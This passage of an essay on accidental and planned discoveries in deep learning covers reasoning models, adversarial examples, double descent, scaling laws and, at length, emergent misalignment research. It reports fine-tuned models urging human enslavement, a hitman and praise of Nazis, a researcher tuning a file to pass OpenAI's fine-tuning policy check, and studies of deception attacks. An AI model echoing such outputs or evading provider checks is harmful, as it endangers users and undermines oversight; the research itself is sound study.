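The people who built o1 also describe a long search. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview from soon after the release, Brown says years of research went into the model and a lot of it "didn't actually pan out". OpenAI's leaders believed something in this direction had to work, and kept funding it after early setbacks. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at the company trying to improve models' mathematics, partly by building special-purpose systems. Akkaya had joined to work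 on robotics, which she then thought was the way forward.

The team wanted the model to backtrack, meaning to detect that it had gone wrong and try another approach. After long discussions about how to build this in, they decided to at least try just letting the model think for longer, as a baseline. Backtracking and self-correction then appeared "almost emergently", in Brown's words. Lightman had doubted he would ever see this in a system that only predicts one token after another. He remembers reading outputs in which the model wrote that it was stuck and took a step back. The same model, trained by reinforcement learning, scored higher on mathematics than any of the special-purpose systems.

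The researchers found what they were looking for, by a simpler method than they had expected. Brown had suggested for much of the project that they let the model think for longer. Walpole's rule would exclude this discovery, and so would the wider definition of an accidental discovery, since no error or chance event seems to have been involved. The story may have become tidier in retelling, and the team gives few technical details that outsiders could check. But the failures they mention are what one would expect from a deliberate search.

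o1 also depended on the earlier, unplanned finding. By the time of its release, people had known for four years that a model could do better by writing out its steps. Reinforcement learning turned something that users had to coax out of a model into something it did reliably by itself.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment"

A few months later, a public dispute began over whether such training creates an ability or only brings out an existing one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format, but the researchers didn't tell it how to reason.

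During training, the share of problems that DeepSeek's model solved at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers also became much longer. An intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and went back over its steps. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a sign that a model can develop advanced ways of solving problems if it is simply given the right incentives.

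Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore and their colleagues replied within weeks. They found that base models, including the one DeepSeek had started from, already produced phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" and went back over their own work before any reinforcement learning. Much of this apparent rechecking didn't lead to a better answer.

They also attributed part of the growth in length to the training algorithm, which divided the reward or penalty for each answer by the number of tokens in it. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token in the longer answer gets only a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, which can be enough to make a model's answers grow longer even if the extra length doesn't help.

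The reply undermines the idea that self-correction first appeared during DeepSeek's training, but it doesn't explain the rise from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on a hard mathematics competition. A model can sometimes write "wait" without being able to solve most of the problems.

Another group, at Tsinghua University, approached the question in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

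1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1 percent, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 256 attempts will include at least one success 92 percent of the time. The group found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. This suggests that the training had mostly made rare successes common, at least in the models they tested.

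A model given hundreds of attempts may hit on the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get almost a quarter of the problems right at least once in 256 tries at each. The group read some of the solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning among them, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore falls somewhere between GPT-3's hidden arithmetic and the network that grokked. Its base model could already correct itself, but only occasionally and often without benefit, and training made the ability reliable. Whether the base model counts as having the ability depends on how many failures one tolerates. A test that allows one attempt will usually miss an ability that appears once in a hundred attempts, even though further training may be enough to make it routine.

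## How much luck did the discovery of emergent misalignment take?

Chain of thought was a useful ability that people found in a finished model. In late 2024, two researchers came across something less welcome. They fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes, and it began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment, which means broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow flawed task. (An AI system is misaligned if it acts against human values or its developers' intentions.)

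*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) credits Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and Anna Sztyber-Betley of Warsaw University of Technology with discovering emergent misalignment. Jan Betley later described how the discovery happened and where it could have gone differently, so this case is much better documented than grokking.

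### A leftover experiment

Betley's team had been studying whether a language model can describe behaviour it learned in fine-tuning. They found that it largely could, and submitted a paper on this to a conference with a deadline of 1 October 2024. They could have released the paper soon afterwards, but decided to run more experiments first.

One leftover idea was to train a model to write insecure code and then ask it whether it did so. An earlier attempt had failed because an automatic check in OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the training file, in which too many examples seemed to violate OpenAI's policies. Betley tried again. He removed examples with suspicious variable names, such as "evil_payload", but this wasn't enough. He then had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each example would look to a layperson, and searched for the cut-off that kept the most examples while still getting the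 file accepted.

While trying out the resulting model, he asked it how aligned it was with human values. He says he doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code. The model rated itself much lower than the original model rated itself. When he told Sztyber-Betley, she suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some number of tries the model gave a clearly malicious answer.

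A shorter account by Betley, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, makes the last steps look less like chance. The team had just learned that models describe their own learned behaviour fairly well, so when a model described itself as misaligned, it made sense to check. Someone without that background might have dismissed the low rating as noise, so following it up took the sagacity in Walpole's definition.

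Later evidence suggests the rating was a good clue. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, compared 15 versions of OpenAI models before fine-tuning, after it, and after further training meant to undo the damage. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated at 0.79 with the harmfulness of their answers.

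### How they could have missed it

Betley lists seven points at which the team could have missed the discovery. The team could have published the first paper without more experiments, or spent less time on them. The insecure-code experiment was a low priority for him, and he spent the first month after the deadline on other things. He could have given up on OpenAI's check, or the check could have been a little stricter. A stricter check would have left him with a smaller training file, and the team later found that the effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000. He might not have asked about human values, and Sztyber-Betley might not have suggested looking further.

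Finally, the discovery took some luck in sampling. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ. With the wording the team eventually settled on, only about 5 percent of answers to the "three thoughts" question were misaligned. By the same formula as for repeated attempts at a mathematics problem, the chance of seeing at least one such answer is 23 percent for 5 answers, 64 percent for 20 and 99.4 percent for 100. It takes 14 answers to get better than even odds. Betley doesn't remember his original wording, but he is sure he took far fewer than 100 samples.

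The choice of model mattered too. Betley says the effect is much stronger in GPT-4o than in the best open model the team found. Switching to an open model would have been an obvious way around OpenAI's check, and he might then have seen nothing unusual.

Some of these seven points were decisions, such as persisting with the rejected file, and missing one clue would not have ruled out finding another, so treating them as independent coin flips, with odds of 1 in 128, would be a mistake. Betley says somebody else on the team might have asked the model whether it was aligned, or what it thought about humans and AIs, though he still thinks the team was very lucky.

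The published results make the sampling look less lucky, at least for the eight questions the team selected for its main tests. On average, 20 percent of the model's answers to those questions were misaligned, so someone who asked each question once would have had at least an 83 percent chance of seeing a misaligned answer (1 − 0.8⁸, and more if the rates differ between questions). But in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* released for the 2026 article, one referee points out that misalignment dropped a lot on 48 other questions that the team had fixed in advance. Somebody asking a few questions of their own could easily have seen only normal answers.

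### What the experiments found

The team first released its results in February 2025 and presented them at ICML, a machine learning conference, that summer. The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for coding help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies the file, then lets everyone with access to the computer change the copy.

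After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests, as intended. But it also said that AIs should enslave humans, suggested that a woman fed up with her husband hire a hitman, and praised Nazis. The team had the original GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, discarded incoherent answers, and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the eight main questions. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time, while the rate for weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini was close to zero.

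The team then varied the training data to find the cause. Training on secure code produced no such misalignment, which rules out fine-tuning on code as the cause. Almost all of the misalignment also disappeared when the insecure code stayed the same but the user asked for it, for example to use in a computer security class, so the code itself can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the code seems to show, since giving a novice code with a hidden flaw is malicious, while giving a teacher the example they asked for is helpful.

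The researchers also compared their model with "jailbroken" models, which they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment, while the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. It seems the researchers could easily have missed the discovery, because anyone reassured by the model's refusal in the napalm test would have stopped there.

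Another dataset contained no code. The team told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, and its answers included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction to be evil. The fine-tuned model became misaligned too, but mainly when the format of the questions was similar to that of the training data.

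Base models can also become misaligned in this way, so the effect doesn't depend on the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. In their conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues report that a base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58 percent of the time when the prompt labelled its side of the conversation "Assistant", but less than 6 percent when the label was "User_2". There is reason for some caution about the exact rates, because the team had to put the questions inside coding requests, which resemble the training data, to get usable answers from base models.

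Emergent misalignment resembles grokking only superficially. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that removing weight decay made little difference, and that misalignment levelled off after one pass through the data. Misalignment rose gradually during training, with no sudden jump after a long delay.

### Did anyone expect it?

Before releasing the results, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know about them. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, described the survey in a thread that *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes. The researchers read a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

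This probably understates how hard the results were to predict, because the respondents only had to judge outcomes that somebody had already thought of. But they judged surprise, not probability, so we can't tell from the survey how badly a forecaster would have done. The survey also seems to have been informal, since Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from mid-2026. He also says he isn't aware of any theory or argument that had predicted the effect.

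After the release, a number of people on Twitter said they had expected the result. One of them, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it and was still surprised. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, he predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would unpredictably disturb others. That was right, but much less specific than predicting that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Hitler.

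The referees for *Nature* disagreed too about whether the result was surprising. One found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another didn't, because earlier work had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, so narrow training could easily switch refusal off. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal is a separate matter, since their model mostly kept refusing harmful requests and gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Their reply seems right, and the comparison with jailbroken models supports it. The earlier work might have led someone to expect a model that complied with any request, which isn't what the team found.

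### Personas, and a challenge to them

Evans (2025) offered an early explanation in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk from that April. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to slip security holes into a novice's code, so each training step that makes such code more probable also makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could fit the training data by being malicious only about code, but nothing in that data rewards it for staying helpful elsewhere. Evans later added that an assistant who is sneaky about Python but ethical about everything else would be a very strange character, which pretraining text is unlikely to contain. A generally bad character is easier for the model to imitate.

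In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many features, which people can often match to concepts. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in models fine-tuned on bad advice. They then raised and lowered the activity of each one to see how the answers changed, and narrowed the list to ten.

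The most powerful feature was one the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. The researchers also trained reasoning models by rewarding bad answers, and some wrote in their chains of thought that they should adopt a "bad boy" persona. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on only about 200 harmless examples removed its misalignment, at least by the researchers' measure.

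Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extended the idea to AI assistants in general. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation and is strongest for prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning each model, they recorded its internal activity on 822 test prompts and on the fine-tuning data, and measured how far each prompt was from the average of that data. They then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evil. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they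 instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no such difference.

The form of the training data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues also looked for a single internal direction that represents misalignment in every model. The directions were similar for models trained on different kinds of bad advice, but the insecure-code direction was nearly unrelated to the one from bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

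This is good evidence against one universal "evil" switch, and it fits the earlier finding that questions in a coding format bring out more misalignment. But it doesn't make the original discovery predictable, because a researcher can use the distances to predict which prompts fine-tuning will affect most only after learning that there is an effect and what to score. The −0.73 also somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer of each network that gave the best result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

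There may also be less to explain than people thought, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Claims that misalignment is easy to repair therefore call for caution. The basic finding still held, since narrow training produced misalignment in these experiments too.

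### Who else was close?

Another group, at the University of Stuttgart, published a closely related result in the same month as Betley's team. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues were studying how someone could make a model deceptive. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on just 100 misleading answers to trivia questions, then gave the models 150 prompts meant to provoke offensive replies. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. The models produced hateful stereotypes even though the training data contained none.

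The Stuttgart group found the effect deliberately, by designing a test of whether a model that learned to mislead people about facts would also go wrong about norms. For each prompt, they took the most toxic of ten answers, which makes a rare behaviour much easier to catch. If 5 percent of answers are toxic, a set of ten will include at least one about 40 percent of the time.

Their finding was narrower, since they tested for toxicity and not for a desire to enslave humanity. But in 2026 members of the group described their earlier result as a case of what was "later termed" emergent misalignment. In their new experiments, wrong trivia answers made GPT-4.1 models considerably more harmful than insecure code did. So at least one other line of research led to much the same finding, without a lenient file check or an unplanned question. Such near-simultaneous findings are common in science.

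It is less clear that people would have found the effect during ordinary work. Wang and colleagues found that insecure code had to make up at least 75 percent of the training examples to cause misalignment, so a few bad examples in a dataset might not cause it. When they used flawed data written by people instead of by a model, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. Someone who saw this by chance could have blamed a botched training run.

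Betley's team seems to have been very lucky to find the effect when it did, but other researchers would probably have found it anyway. The Stuttgart result might have led them to the broader effect within months, though they could also have dismissed that result as one more way to make a chatbot offensive. Betley worries that other people come just as close to such findings but miss them. Evans gives an example in the 2026 interview. Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure their dangerous abilities. Those models also had some malicious tendencies that nobody had intended and that the people using them inside the company had not noticed.

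## Which other findings were accidental, and which advances were planned?

Grokking and emergent misalignment were both accidental discoveries that surprised the people who made them. Deliberate experiments can also have odd results, and several other findings in deep learning are reputed to be accidents mainly because their results were so odd. Of six more cases, only the first looks like an outright accident.

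### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The change to a photograph can be too small to see and still make the network identify a different object with high confidence.

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, discovered adversarial examples in 2011. According to Chadha's *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), a set of lecture notes, he was trying to understand how an image-recognition network works. He took a picture of one object and had an algorithm adjust it step by step so that the network would classify it as another. The network changed its answer, but the picture looked almost the same to a human eye, though one might have expected it to start looking like the second object. The notes are second-hand, but they seem to follow a lecture by Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors.

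Szegedy told Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, that the examples then lay in his drawer for almost two years because he was "too lazy" to publish them. He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Eventually his colleague Wojciech Zaremba suggested a joint paper on various odd properties of networks. Some of the others dropped out, so the paper that appeared in December 2013 was mostly about adversarial examples. A decade later, ICLR (2024), a machine learning conference, named it runner-up for its Test of Time Award.

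The same altered picture could fool a second network trained on different images, so a quirk of one network couldn't explain the effect. People first suspected that networks were too nonlinear or had fitted their training data too closely. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are fooled mainly because they are too linear, behaving too much like simple weighted sums.

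Suppose a model multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 numbers. Say that every weight has a size of 0.01, and that somebody changes every number by 0.004 (about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record), always in the direction that raises the total. The total then rises by

150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6

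If the total is the log odds of one label over another, this multiplies the odds by about 400. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.015. This is why ordinary noise does little harm and nobody had run into the problem by chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues also lowered a network's error rate on handwritten digits by training it on adversarial examples. But the discovery of these examples mostly exposed a weakness that image networks already had. The weakness would have come out soon anyway, since Battista Biggio's group was deliberately looking for ways to fool classifiers and, according to Chadha's notes, carried out another successful attack in 2013.

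### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) is harder to classify. Alec Radford and his colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They hoped it would learn a useful representation of text as a side effect, and tested this by using its 4,096 internal values to predict whether a review was favourable.

A simple classifier built on those values was right on 91.8 percent of a standard set of film-review sentences, up from a previous best of 90.2 percent. With only 11 labelled examples, it matched an earlier system that used 6,920.

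The researchers made the unplanned discovery while fitting the classifier. They used a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero, and noticed that surprisingly few of the 4,096 values were still in use. Looking more closely, they found that a single value carried almost all of the information about sentiment. They could make the network write positive or negative reviews by overwriting that value while it generated text.

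The team was "very surprised" that the network had learned an interpretable concept of sentiment by predicting characters. Still, they had been looking for a good representation of sentiment, and the record score came from that search. They discovered by accident where in the network the information was.

### Double descent

Statisticians usually split the error that a fitted model makes on new examples into three parts:

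expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error from a model that is too simple to capture the pattern. Variance is error from predictions that depend on which examples happened to be in the training set. Noise is variation in the data that nobody could predict. In the textbook account, adding parameters lowers bias but raises variance, so error on new data falls to a minimum and then rises, forming a U-shaped curve. A model large enough to fit its training data perfectly should be well past the minimum, where error is high.

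Yet people were routinely training large neural networks to fit their data perfectly, and the networks did well on new examples. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, set out to explain this. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a summary of the research, also traces their discovery to confusion about this puzzle.

In one experiment they used a simplified two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values, so only the second layer is trained. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of random features. Error on new digits first followed the U, then peaked at 10,000 features, equal to the number of training digits, where the model classified digits no better than chance. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U. They called the whole shape double descent.

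Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. An ordinary network needs about one parameter per output for each training example. Belkin and colleagues trained networks on 4,000 images of digits, with ten possible answers, and found the peak at about 40,000 parameters. A network of that size has about 50 units in its middle layer.

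At the threshold, essentially only one function fits the data, so training produces that function even if it bends wildly to pass through every noisy point. With more parameters, many functions fit perfectly, and common training methods tend to find one with small weights, which is usually smoother. When Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced a measure of the size of the weights from about 695 to 159.

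Linear regression shows this most simply. Suppose a model has p parameters and n training examples, and its inputs are random and independent. If several solutions fit perfectly, it takes the one with the smallest weights. The error that comes from noise in the training labels is then roughly

σ² p / (n − p) when p is less than n

σ² n / (p − n) when p is greater than n

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 100 examples, this error is σ² at 50 parameters, 9σ² at 90 and 99σ² at 99. On the other side of the threshold it is 10σ² at 110 parameters, σ² at 200 and only 0.11σ² at 1,000.

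*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the old split into bias and variance still holds, but variance doesn't keep rising as models grow. It adds that double descent doesn't mean larger models always generalise better. For instance, the formulas above leave out bias, which can get worse.

Several researchers had noticed the effect before Belkin and colleagues, who thought earlier researchers might have overlooked it. Loog, Viering and colleagues described this earlier work in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), a letter to the journal that had published Belkin's paper. In 1989, Vallet and colleagues found the effect with artificial data. They varied the number of examples instead of the number of parameters, but the effect depends on the ratio between the two. Opper and colleagues soon proved in a special case that error falls as one moves away from the peak. In 1998,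 Skurichina and Duin showed that adding random features could improve a model at the peak, and two years later Duin published curves from real data that look much like Belkin's.

Nearly thirty years passed after the first of these sightings before the field took notice. Belkin and colleagues offer some good reasons. Classical statistics mostly used small, fixed sets of inputs. People who used more flexible models nearly always added some form of smoothing, which flattens the peak. The peak is also narrow, so anyone who tries only a few model sizes can miss it. The common practice of stopping training when the test error stops improving hides it too.

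In later work, Belkin and colleagues found the curve in both ordinary neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Andrea Montanari, a Stanford statistician, told Communications of the ACM that Belkin's most important discovery was how general the effect is. The random forest result is less convincing, because the horizontal axis counts the leaves on a tree up to the threshold and the trees themselves after it, and averaging more trees should reduce variance anyway.

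Mathematicians can now derive the curve exactly for linear regression and some related models. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that there is still no complete theory for deep networks.

Double descent, at least in the version that became famous, was therefore more a late recognition than an accident. It also changed practice less than one might expect, because people were already using large networks. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs, could take a billion parameters, which is more than many networks trained on it had. Today's language models usually see far more tokens than they have parameters, so they probably also have too few parameters to fit their training data exactly.

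### The scaling law that Chinchilla corrected

The 2020 scaling-law work by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues also addressed a practical question, which is how large a model to train with a given amount of computing power. Training takes roughly

C = 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. On a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has to train on less text. Kaplan's team estimated that the best N grows as C to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5.

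Under the first rule, a developer with a hundred times more computing power should train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more text. Under the second, which is DeepMind's, the model and the text should each be ten times larger. The first rule influenced the size of GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. To test its own rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, a model four times larger trained with about the same computing power.

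DeepMind's team set out to find the best model size for a given compute budget, so the discovery was not accidental. The error in the first scaling rule was unintended, though, and researchers took two more years to find its cause.

The suspected cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run (the warm-up) and lower it later (the decay). Kaplan's team had planned the decay for very long runs and compared models partway through, when the learning rate had hardly come down. Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that this distorted the estimate by making short runs look worse than they needed to.

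Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the original method and got an exponent of 0.84 on one of their two datasets, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for the amount of text in each batch. They then corrected the method one part at a time.

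Kaplan's team had not counted the computation in the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a score for every possible token. That layer accounted for about 10 percent of the total computation in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71.

The warm-up was also too long. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run, but by Chinchilla's ratio, a model with 5 million parameters should train on only about 100 million tokens in total. Small models had to train on far more text than was efficient to get past the warm-up, so the best amount of text seemed to grow very slowly with the budget. Shortening the warm-up for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60.

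Matching the decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, lowered the exponent only to 0.57. The rest of the gap came from using the same settings for every model size. For example, a batch size of half a million tokens allows only about 200 weight updates in a run of 100 million tokens. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and other settings separately for each model size, they got 0.50 without any decay. The learning-rate schedule did distort the first fit, but mainly through the warm-up.

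All of these problems shrink as models grow. They caused such large errors because a scaling law is a line fitted to results from small models, and an oversight that would hardly matter in GPT-3 can distort those results enough to change the line's slope.

The original method overestimated the loss of small models and underestimated the computation they required, and these errors nearly offset each other. As a result, the original and fully corrected curves of loss against computing power almost coincide over the range that Porian and colleagues tested. A forecaster could have predicted loss quite well from the original curve while choosing the wrong model size, so good predictions of one quantity are weak evidence that the method behind them is sound.

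### Random rewards and subliminal learning

In 2025, Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute that followed, reports that random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The researchers were testing bad rewards on purpose, but presumably few people expected random ones to produce almost three-quarters of the improvement that correct ones did.

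The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Other model families, such as Llama, improved little or got worse. Even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, held after the model's release.

One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers gave Qwen the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it reconstructed the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that bad rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also reports that Qwen's scores before training were probably too low, because the prompt format didn't suit the model.

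Shao and colleagues had a different explanation, based on a limit in the training algorithm that stops any one update from raising a token's probability by more than a certain proportion, often 20 percent. A token with a probability of 90 percent can't rise that much anyway, while a token at 1 percent soon reaches the limit. Random updates may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do, and this Qwen model tends to reason by writing code, which often works.

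*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) casts doubt on both accounts. Its experiments used training data that does not appear among Qwen's listed sources, and it attributes the limit's effect mainly to a change in how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and settings.

On any of these accounts, much of the ability that training seemed to teach was already in the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to estimate how much performance further training could bring out. One test replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. Training went very differently with and without the instruction to solve a maths problem, which suggests that the instruction alone can prompt useful behaviour for random rewards to strengthen.

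In another result from 2025, a model picked up a preference that its training data didn't visibly contain. Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy chose owls more than 60 percent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. They named the effect subliminal learning, and found that it mostly didn't occur when the two models had different base models.

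A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change in weights that separates the first model (the teacher) from the original, and let J be a matrix that describes how the outputs change when the weights do. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about JΔ. One small step of training a copy to imitate those outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

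Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

This can't be negative, whatever the outputs are about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore tends to make the copy more like the teacher in general, including in its animal preferences. The argument doesn't apply if the models start from different weights.

Cloud and colleagues call the effect "surprising", but that doesn't mean they found it by accident. Betley's team had already spread misalignment through number sequences that contained obvious clues such as 666. Removing the clues to see if the effect persists looks like a natural next experiment.

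### What planned advances owed to chance

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. The right label was missing from its top five guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They had set out to show that a large network could win with enough labelled images and fast enough chips. Researchers had been using networks of the same basic design since 1989. The timing depended a lot on other people's work, including graphics cards made for video games and a huge set of labelled photographs.

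Some details of AlexNet were accidental. The network didn't fit in the memory of one graphics card, so the team split it across two. In every run, the first layer on one card came to specialise in colour, while the first layer on the other mostly didn't respond to it. The team hadn't planned this, but it had little to do with why AlexNet won.

Residual networks began with an anomaly. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft were trying to train deeper networks, and found that one with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on its own training data. This made little sense, because the extra layers could simply have passed their input along unchanged. So the team made that easy. Each block of layers computes a correction F(x), and the network adds it to the block's input:

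output = x + F(x)

If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push F(x) toward zero. With this change, the team trained networks of up to 152 layers for the ImageNet competition and won with an error rate of 3.57 percent. The anomaly fits Merton's description of a serendipitous observation fairly well, but the researchers found it while working on the problem they later solved. Another group had published a similar shortcut a few months earlier.

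The Transformer, published in 2017, was also planned. Translation systems of the time processed sentences one word at a time, which made training slow. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, wanted to use attention instead, which lets a network process all the words at once. Their system scored 28.4 on BLEU for English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. Noam Shazeer, by his own account, joined the team by chance after overhearing some of the others discussing the idea in a corridor.

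Planned experiments can also produce improvements that researchers don't understand. In 2020 Shazeer used deliberate trial and error to test several variants of one component of the Transformer. He found that some worked better and attributed their success to "divine benevolence".

### The cases side by side

The table applies the three questions from the pulsar example to every case so far. "Already there" means the ability or effect existed before anyone noticed it, even if it was in a model the discoverers had just trained. The last column gives the main effect of each finding. Seven findings changed what models could do or what people could get them to do, and seven mainly changed what people understood.

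All three clear accidents are in the second group. Of the seven that changed abilities, only chain of thought was even partly accidental. Some entries are judgement calls, and a curiosity can become useful later, as adversarial examples did when people began training on them.

| Case | Sought? | Predicted? | Already there? | Mainly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | No | Apparently not | No | Understanding |
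| In-context learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, in GPT-2 | Abilities |
| Chain of thought | Partly | Apparently not | Yes | Abilities |
| Long reasoning in o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | In outline | Partly | Abilities |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Apparently not | Yes, after fine-tuning | Understanding |
| Adversarial examples | No | Partly, by security researchers | Yes | Understanding |
| Sentiment neuron | Partly | Apparently not | Yes | Understanding |
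| Double descent | Yes, as the answer to a puzzle | Yes, in special cases | Yes | Understanding |
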